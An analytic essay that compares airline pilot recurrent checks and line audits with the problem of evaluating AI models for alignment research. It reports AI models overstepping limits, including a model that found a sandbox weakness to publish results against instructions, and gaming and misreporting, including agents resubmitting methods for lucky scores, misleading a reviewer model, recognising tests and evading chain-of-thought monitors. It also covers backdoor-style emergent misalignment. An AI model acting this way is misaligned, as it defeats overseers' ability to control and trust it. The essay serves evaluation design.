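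Calibration training is meant to narrow such gaps by having examiners grade the same recording and discuss why their grades differed. A fair trial would include a second group of examiners who grade the same recordings without the discussion, because people may become more consistent simply by grading more crews. Both groups would also be tested on new recordings, since examiners might only have learned the right answers to the old ones.

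Examiners could agree more without grading more accurately, because those who learn together may learn the same mistake, such as forgiving any crew that communicates politely. An airline can check their grades for height and speed against the simulator's recording, but an examiner has to infer situational awareness from what the pilot says and does.

For the altimeter fault, Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as having checked the other instruments if he or she mentioned them or turned to look. They would have missed a pilot who silently glanced across without moving her head, and given credit to one who looked but took nothing in. Examiners who grade competencies from lists of visible behaviours could likewise all agree on what a pilot did and still be wrong about what she understood.

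Performance also varies between crews. Researchers at the Halden project in Norway put several crews of licensed reactor operators through the same simulated accidents, and others later did the same at a US plant's simulator. The crews worked at different speeds and took different routes through the procedures. An inspector who watches one crew handle one accident therefore cannot tell whether a poor result is due to the plant's training, that particular crew or the choice of accident. To separate these causes, the plant would have to run several crews through several accidents, with more than one examiner grading each run.

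## What happens outside the test: observed flights, records and case reports

An airline captain spends a few days a year with examiners and instructors and flies several hundred hours with nobody grading her. Simulator experiments can show how well pilots handle a problem set by researchers, but not how carefully a crew works through a checklist when the flight is already late. To learn that, someone has to watch ordinary flights, compare pilots' test results with what they did later, or trace an accident back to the crew's earlier check results.

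### Observers who don't grade

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used what its new crew resource management course taught on ordinary flights. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), Delta already had results from line-oriented simulator training and line checks. Many managers thought these were good at revealing weak skills but poor at showing how crews normally worked together. Experienced pilots learn ways of saving time, but according to the FAA's advisory circular *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), examiners rarely see them because pilots usually fly a line check "by the book".

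Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas at Austin for help. Within three months, observers had ridden in a spare seat on the flight deck on more than 450 scheduled flights. In 1996 the researchers and Continental Airlines added a systematic record of crews' errors, and the method became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). By 2018 the LOSA Collaborative, which helps airlines run these audits, had worked with more than 80 operators and gathered 25,000 observations, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2018).

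To start an audit, the airline's management and its pilots' union agree that nobody will face discipline over what an observer sees. Often each side lists the people it would accept as observers, and they pick those on both lists. Most are the airline's own pilots, but a few come from outside because insiders may no longer notice hazards they meet every day. The observers train for several days, make practice flights and compare notes.

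Before each flight, the observer asks the crew's permission, and takes another flight if they refuse. The observer is supposed to interrupt only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Observers are not allowed to record names, dates or flight numbers. Writing up a single flight can take them three or four hours. A panel from the airline then checks the forms and removes mistakes, such as an "error" that broke no written procedure.

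Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, describe a crew that intends to land on one runway but enters the parallel runway in the flight computer. The observer would record this as an error. If the crew's cross-check misses it and the aircraft starts flying towards the wrong runway, the observer also records an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed or configuration that the crew caused and that clearly reduces safety. Problems from outside the crew, such as a thunderstorm or a late change of runway, count as threats.

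The results describe the airline rather than any one captain. If 5 per cent of crews make a mistake with a required callout during the descent, the problem may lie with those crews, but if half of all crews do, the FAA would suspect the procedure. An examiner who checks one captain at a time would have difficulty telling these cases apart.

### What the observers recorded

Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006:

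| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Flights with at least one threat | 97% |
| Flights with at least one crew error | About 80% |
| Errors that the crew did not notice or did not respond to | About 45% |
| Errors that led to another error or an undesired aircraft state | About 25% |
| Flights with an undesired aircraft state | About a third |
| Flights with an unstable approach | 5% |
| Unstable approaches that the crew abandoned | 5% |

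The pilots on these flights had presumably passed their checks but still made about three errors per flight. Most of the errors, including many that nobody caught, did no harm. An undesired aircraft state is not always a near miss either, since the category covers a wrong anti-ice setting as well as a turn onto the wrong runway.

The figures for unstable approaches are more worrying, because 95 per cent of crews who had one on an ordinary flight carried on to the runway. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply or out of line when it is already close to the ground, and the crew should normally climb away and try again. Pilots practise climbing away in the simulator, and a captain who carried on to the runway during a proficiency check could expect to fail the manoeuvre.

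Later figures suggest why crews continue unstable approaches. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports on an archive that had grown to more than 20,000 flights, 4 per cent of which had an unstable approach. Crews abandoned 3 per cent of these approaches, landed uneventfully from 87 per cent, and landed long, short or well off the centreline from the other 10 per cent. An unstable approach therefore led to a poor landing on only about one flight in 250. A captain who continues will usually land uneventfully, arrive on time and save fuel, and each success makes it easier to continue the next time.

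ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual for airlines, explains that crews on ordinary flights have to balance safety against getting the passengers there, whereas in training they have only safety to think about. A captain may thus behave differently in the simulator even if she isn't trying to impress anyone, because she has no passengers to deliver on time. A proficiency check shows that she can fly a good missed approach, but it is much weaker evidence that she will choose to fly one. Testing an AI system on research tasks without deadlines or competing demands would have the same limitation.

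Observers also recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure by the crew on 49 per cent of the flights in the later archive. Common examples were running a checklist from memory and omitting an altitude callout. Air traffic control told one Boeing 777 crew to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain told his first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable in good time, and never told the controller.

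According to Werfelman, crews who did not deliberately break any rules made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight. Those with one deliberate breach made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder flights are unlikely to explain the difference.

This still doesn't show that breaking rules causes other mistakes. Careless crews may do more of both, and the way observers code errors may account for part of the pattern. James Klinect, who runs the LOSA Collaborative, told an air safety conference in October 2013 that observers cannot know what a pilot is thinking. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times, observers record one intentional breach. An inattentive crew that never decided to break a rule could therefore be counted among those that did.

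### How far to trust the numbers

The averages in the archive are fairly precise, but a single airline's figures may not be. The FAA recommends at least 50 observed flights for each type of aircraft. If eight of 50 flights have an unstable approach, the true rate could reasonably be from about 8 to 28 per cent.

The FAA also gives an example of an airline whose rate falls from 16 per cent in one audit to 12 per cent three years later. The airline concludes that its changes worked, but if observers watched 300 flights each time, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

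Continental reported a much bigger improvement. After its 1996 audit, the airline put all its pilots through a course on managing errors and made other changes. By 2000, the rate of approaches that missed the airline's criteria had fallen by 70 per cent. This is the method's best-known success, and so large a fall is hard to dismiss. But Klinect and colleagues take the figure from an article by Continental's own manager of human factors training, and do not compare Continental with an airline that had made no changes. The course had also told pilots what the first audit found, so some may have known what the second set of observers would look for.

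Comparisons between airlines are harder still. In IranAir's first audit, as described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 73 per cent of flights had at least one threat, and the average was 2.19 threats per flight. In Merritt and Klinect's archive, the figures were 97 per cent and 4.2. Either IranAir's crews faced fewer threats or its observers recorded fewer of them. The minimum sample for each type of aircraft was only ten flights.

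All these figures depend on pilots behaving normally while an observer sits behind them. The developers worried from the start about what they call "angel performance", in which a crew flies its best because somebody is watching. Klinect and colleagues concede that an audit without the pilots' trust is just an elaborate line check. The safeguards exist mainly to prevent angel performance. Observers stay away from line checks and training flights, and the FAA advises airlines to wait at least a year after a serious accident before an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation.

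Some evidence suggests that the safeguards work. In more than 2,200 observed flights up to 2003, the LOSA Collaborative knew of no pilot who had been disciplined for what an observer saw, and crews seldom refused to take part. Some crews talked openly in front of the observer about breaking a procedure. Pilots trying hard to look good would not do that, though these crews might still have hidden worse habits.

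Lee and Lee (2023), in *Factors Affecting LOSA Data Quality*, asked 122 pilots at a South Korean airline what would affect their flying during a safety audit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the pilots' agreement that they would fly more normally if the observer had never been a manager or examiner averaged 4.98. The published average and spread imply that 121 of them chose the strongest agreement. They also agreed strongly that they would fly more normally if their union ran the audit instead of the company's safety department.

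The pilots were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody watched them fly. Their near-unanimous answer may partly reflect what they thought of managers. Still, it is a reason to choose carefully who observes from the jump seat, since the FAA allows management pilots and instructors on the observation team.

An airline could test for angel performance more directly. Flight data recorders run whether or not an observer is present, so the airline could compare the rate of unstable approaches on observed flights with the rate across all flights in the same months. If pilots fly more carefully when watched, the audit figures in the table understate how often things go wrong. A developer could log an AI system's work far more completely than any observer can record a flight, but would still have to ask whether the system behaved differently because it expected someone to read the logs.

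### Whether failed checks predict accidents

If failing a check predicted accidents years later, airlines would have good reason to keep watching pilots who had failed and then passed. After a fatal crash in 2009, *USA Today* found that in most fatal regional airline accidents of the previous decade, at least one pilot had failed several tests. This doesn't show that failures predict accidents, because a fair comparison also needs the number of pilots with similar records who never had one.

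Even with that number, accidents are so rare that the answer would be uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of a country's 100,000 airline pilots have failed at least two tests, and that pilot error causes ten fatal accidents in 20 years, each involving two pilots. If past failures had no bearing on risk, about two of those 20 pilots would have such a record. If failures doubled a pilot's risk, the expected number would be between three and four. But even if failures had no bearing on risk, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of finding four or more.

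So two decades of accidents might not reveal a doubled risk. Even if the risk were double, more than 99.9 per cent of the pilots with two failures would have no fatal accident in those 20 years. An airline that dismissed them all would lose thousands of safe pilots along with a handful of dangerous ones.

The airline's response to a failure also distorts the comparison. A pilot who fails gets more training, and one who keeps failing may lose the job. If the training works, a failed check will predict few later accidents because the airline corrected the weaknesses that the check revealed.

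Less serious events, such as unstable approaches, are more common than accidents, so a researcher would need far fewer flights to test whether pilots with poor grades fly more of them. But the FAA insists that nobody should be able to connect a LOSA observation with an individual, so an airline cannot match what observers saw to the pilots' check results. Pilots might accept an outside body that linked the two sets of records and then destroyed the names, but one leak could end the candour that makes the observations useful. The public evidence is too limited to say how well a failed check predicts an accident.

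### When the deadlines moved

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many pilots could keep flying on training and checks that would normally have been too old, which superficially resembles an experiment in doing without checks. In spring 2020, simulators closed, travel restrictions kept pilots from reaching many that stayed open, and airlines parked much of their fleets. The FAA gave airlines extra months to complete recurrent training and checks, and European authorities extended the validity of licences and ratings.

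The extensions coincided with other changes in flying. Airlines flew far fewer flights, which left fewer chances for an accident, and the pilots whose checks were late were often short of practice too. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported that the rate of unstable approaches more than doubled early in the pandemic. Lack of practice could explain this, but so could lighter traffic, which let controllers offer crews more direct routes and left them less distance in which to descend and slow down.

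In September 2020 a Lion Air jet ran off the runway while landing at Medan in Indonesia. Investigators reported that both pilots had flown little or not at all in the preceding months. Lack of practice may have contributed, but pilots who fly regularly also run off runways, and we can't tell from this case whether any effect came from the lack of flying or from a late proficiency check.

The simple inspection model suggests that the effect of the delay alone would have been very hard to see. If a yearly check catches 80 per cent of faults, stretching the interval to 15 months means the average fault goes undetected for just over 11 months instead of 9. If 2 per cent of fit pilots develop a fault each year, the share of unfit pilots would eventually rise from about 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. A single postponed check would raise it by less. No one could detect a change that small in an airline's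 accident record, so the lack of an obvious wave of accidents does not show that the ordinary deadlines are too strict.

First-look grades, given before any practice, would have been more useful. An airline could have used them to compare pilots who came back three months late with those who came back on time, adjusting for how much each pilot had flown. Regulators could have made this comparison a condition of the extension.

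Sometimes pilots miss deadlines without the regulator's permission. Eze (2026), in *NCAA Moves to Expose Syndicate Racketeering AMEL, Pilot Licenses*, reports that a Nigerian government task force found some private-jet pilots had gone 24 to 26 months without a proficiency check. The task force was looking for illegal charter flights, so these pilots were probably not typical. It also warned that the renewal process did not properly distinguish private pilots from those flying for airlines. A pilot who changed jobs might therefore keep training in the simulator only once a year when the new job required it more often.

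### Colgan Air 3407 and Atlas Air 3591

On the night of 12 February 2009, the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 let their turboprop's speed fall too low as they approached Buffalo, New York. The control column shook to warn them of a stall. The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

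The captain had passed his tests on this type of aircraft months earlier. He had practised recovering at the first signs of a stall, but pilots generally know during training that a stall is coming. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that such training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall, which agrees with the experiments on surprise in the 747 simulator.

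The NTSB also found that the captain had failed three practical tests for FAA certificates and ratings before he joined Colgan, and had mentioned only one on his application. Airlines at the time had to ask recent employers for an applicant's records, but did not have to obtain the FAA's record of failed tests. The captain had more trouble with tests at Colgan, and each time he trained further and passed. The NTSB found that the airline's electronic records were not detailed enough to show the pattern.

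If examiners disregard earlier failures once a pilot passes, they lose useful evidence. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of fit pilots and 20 per cent of unfit ones pass a check. Suppose a pilot who starts with a 10 per cent chance of being unfit fails and then passes. If the extra training changed nothing, the chance rises to 27 per cent, because the failure is stronger evidence than the pass. After a second failure and another pass, it is 56 per cent. Good training should lower these figures, but an airline cannot tell whether it has without looking at the pilot's whole sequence of results.

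Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo, was descending towards Houston on 23 February 2019 when one of the pilots accidentally triggered the automatic mode for abandoning a landing. This increased the engines' power. The first officer, who was flying, became disoriented and pushed the nose down into a steep dive. The captain did not take over in time, and all three people on board died.

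This first officer had struggled in training at several airlines, and instructors had seen him act impulsively when something unexpected happened. He left two of those employers off his application to Atlas, and the NTSB judged the omission deliberate. Atlas did obtain records from another airline, where he had failed to qualify as a captain. But it relied on outside agents to pick out anything worrying in applicants' records, and it never properly considered that failure.

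In 2010, after the Colgan crash, Congress told the FAA to create a shared database of pilots' records. The database was still unfinished when Atlas hired the first officer in 2017, and the NTSB listed the FAA's delay among the factors that contributed to the Atlas crash. The FAA issued the final rule for the Pilot Records Database in 2021, and the database fully replaced the older system in September 2024. Airlines report the results of pilots' training and checks, disciplinary action and the reasons pilots leave. The FAA adds failed tests for certificates, accidents and enforcement action. An airline must review a new pilot's file before letting the pilot fly.

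The database should make it much harder for a pilot to hide a past employer. It would have helped less with the record that Atlas already had and did not weigh. It may also give check pilots one more reason to coach a colleague instead of recording a failure, because they know the failure will follow the colleague from job to job.

These two crashes show in detail how a warning can get lost, but not how often that happens. Investigators reviewed both pilots' files knowing that the flights had crashed. Other airlines no doubt hired people with similar files who flew safely for decades, and the NTSB had no reason to investigate them. It is also uncertain whether Colgan or Atlas would have rejected these men had they known everything. Still, the cases give a developer good reason to keep records of an AI system's failures, and those of its earlier versions, after the system is retrained and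 passes.

### The Air Canada captain

In June 2026, police in Peel Region, near Toronto, charged a former Air Canada pilot after a fraud and forgery investigation. According to Narcity's *Air Canada captain piloted more than 900 flights without proper licence* (2026), a Canadian Press report, police allege he became a captain in 2009 without the licence the job required. They say he flew more than 900 flights, some on the airline's largest jets, before retiring in 2025. He held a commercial pilot's licence, and police allege he used fraudulent documents to claim the higher one. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of the report.

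Air Canada (2026) replied that the incident had not compromised safety. All its pilots have recurrent training every six months and a flight check every year, and this pilot "met or exceeded" the training requirements. But he lacked an airline transport pilot licence, which candidates obtain by passing written examinations. The airline said that it removed him from duty as soon as it discovered the problem and reported it to the regulator, Transport Canada. It then audited its other pilots and found no similar cases.

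If the allegations and the airline's account are both true, his checks were probably sound tests of flying, but they could not reveal the missing qualification. Air Canada says its check pilots also inspect licences twice a year. If they did so throughout his 16 years as a captain, about 30 inspections missed the problem before a routine evaluation in March 2025 found "anomalies" in his documents. Repeated inspections of the same document add little if nobody asks the issuing authority whether it is genuine. Air Canada now verifies the original documents.

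The airline's claim about safety is plausible but hard to prove. His passes are reasonable evidence that he could handle the aircraft, and Childs and colleagues found that private pilots' scores on a written test were unrelated to their errors in the air. The absence of any reported accident adds almost no evidence. If airliners have one fatal accident in every five million flights, even a captain ten times as dangerous as average would have a better than 99.8 per cent chance of completing 900 flights without one.

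Canada's transport minister said he was gratified that the system had detected the problem. John Gradek, a lecturer at McGill University and a former Air Canada executive, wants tighter checks on pilots' documents. The public can infer very little about the detection rate from one detection after 16 years, because undetected forgeries are not counted. Air Canada's clean audit is better evidence, if the auditors confirmed each licence with Transport Canada rather than relying on the airline's own files.

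### Shared answers at Charleston and Malmstrom

In early 2014, the US Navy and the US Air Force each disclosed that people responsible for nuclear equipment had been cheating on tests they had to pass to stay qualified.

The Navy's training site at Charleston, South Carolina, teaches sailors to run the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers. Its instructors are qualified operators who must keep passing examinations. Some of them obtained the answers to a written test for a supervisor's post and passed them to colleagues. The Navy found out when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. Investigators concluded that the cheating had gone on for about seven years, and blamed poor examination security, stress and inattentive leaders. The Navy expelled at least 34 sailors.

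At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nuclear missile launch officers took monthly knowledge tests. Investigators looking into drug offences found that some officers had texted the answers to others. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers.

Most of the missile officers could probably have passed without cheating. When the Air Force retested its missile crews after discovering the cheating, about 95 per cent of them reached the pass mark of 90 per cent. But commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, and held anything less than a perfect score against an officer. Investigators blamed this pressure as well as the officers who gave in to it. The Air Force removed nine commanders from their posts and changed the monthly tests to pass or fail.

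Cheating at Charleston could have let an operator who did not know the material keep a post that required it. At Malmstrom, cheating seems to have hidden fewer unqualified people, but it made the scores useless for comparing officers. Officers had been tempted to cheat because the scores were used to compare them, so removing the scores took away much of the temptation, although those who feared failing still had a reason to want the answers.

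Neither case shows how common cheating is among people who take recurrent tests, and both involved young members of the armed forces under military discipline, who may not behave like civilian reactor operators or airline captains. Nobody discovered either scheme from the test results. A sailor reported one, and investigators found the other while looking for drugs. The commanders wanted high marks and had little reason to be suspicious of them.

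## Evidence on AI models: what changes between checks and how far tests can be trusted

An AI model does not lose skill without practice as a pilot does, because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until somebody trains it again. But developers rarely leave a working model unchanged. Suppose a model passes its developer's check for alignment research in March. By June the developer may have trained it further on coding, given it a search tool and a file of notes from past projects, rewritten its standing instructions, and moved it from experiments that take an afternoon to projects that last a week. Only the extra training changes the parameters, but any of these steps could change what the system does.

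### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adjust a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

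When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so an examiner who did not know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

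Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is also uneven, with fine-tuned models doing much worse on some test questions than on others. A short check might therefore happen to use the questions on which the model still behaves well. They could partly predict the bad answers from the model's internal activity when, before the fine-tuning, it read each question. If that result holds up, a developer could use it to choose questions for a change-triggered check. They also looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example.

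Training meant to make a model safer can have side effects too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes in a prompt, can strengthen misaligned tendencies the model already has. A developer that retrains a model after a failed check should therefore repeat the whole check, not just the part it failed.

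### Drift during long tasks

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. If the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, its behaviour can change without further training, because it acts on what it wrote earlier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as alignment drift, a gradual departure from intended behaviour in which no single step looks abnormal. The survey cites a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it describes as only an order of magnitude. At one interaction a minute, an agent would reach 1,000 in about 17 hours.

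*Agent Drift* (2026) also relies on simulation. It projects that drift could affect nearly half of long-running agents, reduce their success at tasks by 42 per cent and more than triple the need for human help. These projections depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are a poor basis for setting the interval between checks.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured a narrower kind of drift in real models, in which an agent working through a long task oversteps what the user authorised. The researchers ran each task four times. Among tasks on which an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs. If overstepping happened at random in, say, 30 per cent of all runs, that figure would be only about 39 per cent. The failures therefore seem to depend heavily on the task, and a developer with time for 400 test runs would probably learn more from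 400 different tasks than from 100 tasks run four times each.

Agents on long tasks can also lose track of their instructions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for days has to compress the record of what it has done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues had agents work on research projects for six days. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore the problem and how long the paper could be, but later broke them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to details lost in compression. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's own models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A developer that tests an agent for an hour and then uses it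 for a week could easily miss this failure.

### Whether models recognise tests

A captain knows when an examiner is on board, which is one reason airlines also send observers who don't grade anyone. An AI model usually has to infer whether a task is a test.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop OpenAI's models from taking covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking a rule. After the training, covert actions were much rarer in tests. But the models' reasoning also contained more references to possibly being in a test, and the models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. The training may therefore have improved the models' behaviour more in tests than in ordinary use.

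*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly. The researchers collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work for users. Each of 12 models read these records and answered up to five questions about whether each record came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

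They then calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

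At a score of 0.89, if the model's ratings follow bell curves, it could recognise about 80 per cent of tests while mistaking about 20 per cent of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaved whenever it thought a task was real, it would misbehave in about a fifth of its tests, and a developer that ran enough varied tests would probably catch it. At a score of 0.99, it would misbehave in only about a twentieth of them. At either score, a model that misbehaved only rarely would be harder to catch.

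Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked. A model that can do this may never consider the question during a task. The scores also depend on method. Models from different companies have recognisable styles, and which model did the work explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like its records seemed. The researchers corrected for part of this. The models they concentrated on, such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, are older than those that companies now use for their most demanding work.

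Without being asked, some models raise the possibility that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent by the end. These figures are minimums for how often the models recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In other experiments, researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence that awareness affects test results than a correlation would be.

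A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it normally would, but it may also behave worse because it infers that nobody will be harmed in a simulation. A captain who suspects that an observer is an examiner has little reason to fly badly, so the direction of the bias is easier to guess in a line check.

The latest public evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

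thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. This is plausible, but rising awareness does not by itself show how far the scores are off, or even in which direction. It does make an unchanged score less reassuring than it would be for a pilot who took the same check two years running.

Developers can respond by making tests more like real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating how the company's staff use its coding agent. Such tests should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they will miss any kind of work that staff have not yet given it.

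### Research that a benchmark can score

A model that behaved identically in tests and in use could still be a poor researcher. Its research is easiest to grade when the problem comes with a score. In experiments that Chen and colleagues ran with Anthropic, AI agents tried to reduce ten known alignment failures in small models. The failures included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief).

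For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running Opus 4.8, had to approve the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test problems, and they could read one another's results.

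The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closed. The researchers combined the scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score 33 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 43. If it made no progress on the third, it would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

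For all ten failures, models trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods also helped models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than no training in automated audits with conversations of up to five turns. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over. Drilling pilots on one familiar emergency has a similar problem, which is a reason for any renewal test to measure the same quality in several ways.

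Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each person up to eight hours. On all seven failures they tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average to do so. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

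Another of their experiments was closer to the situation in which a developer might defer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That is an impressive score for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 had used the audit to choose among its attempts, so the audit was not an independent test. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements in any of their experiments would persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on a pass from an earlier check.

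### Cheating by the agents

A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards, including their chains of thought, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Other agents built training data to resemble the benchmarks or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. Some did more than one. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it repeated a method that already worked.

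The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 per cent, because nobody knows what share of cases the monitor caught. If it caught half, the rate would be about 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a model more intent on a high score might do worse, such as tampering with the scoring. The launch officers at Malmstrom had a similar incentive to cheat.

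### Research that takes an expert to grade

Much alignment research has no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence answers it. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent, again running Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

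The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of computation, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

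| | Automated alignment researchers | Open-ended research |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Train a small model to show less of a known failure | Answer the central question of an unpublished paper |
| Who or what judged the result | Benchmarks chosen in advance | Authors of the original paper |
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Six days |
| Result | Better than no training on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

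Opus 4.8 did very well on research problems with scores and badly on open questions. A developer that tested it only on scored problems would have had good reason to trust it with more of them, but very little reason to trust its judgment about an open question. The argument for limiting a pass to one kind of research is at least as strong as the argument for limiting a pilot's check to one type of aircraft.

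The agents could also use AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by qualifying their claims and rarely rethought the work. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient, and both agents relied too heavily on its verdict.

Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. That record therefore doesn't show that AI can grade research better than it can do it. To estimate how well the reviewing model distinguishes good work from bad, somebody would have to give it good papers too.

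Human reviewers are not very consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so the actual agreement of 75 per cent gives a kappa of about 0.33, lower than the 0.44 for the two imaginary examiners who each failed ten crews in a hundred.

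The original authors know the question well, so having them grade the work reduces one source of error. But they also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, which adds another. Some of the study's leading researchers had also argued publicly that runaway AI progress was unlikely. The researchers disclosed this, released the reviews, and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, where they saw many of the same faults. Even so, two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended work.

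The agents did not appear to fake results to make their papers look better. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time. In this experiment, the main danger in deferring to the agents would have been that they honestly presented weak research as conclusive. An integrity check would not detect that, and several proposals for deference have to deal with how hard such work is to check.

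### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. After OpenAI began letting some staff use the model under monitoring, it saw behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, then published its results. According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up at this point.

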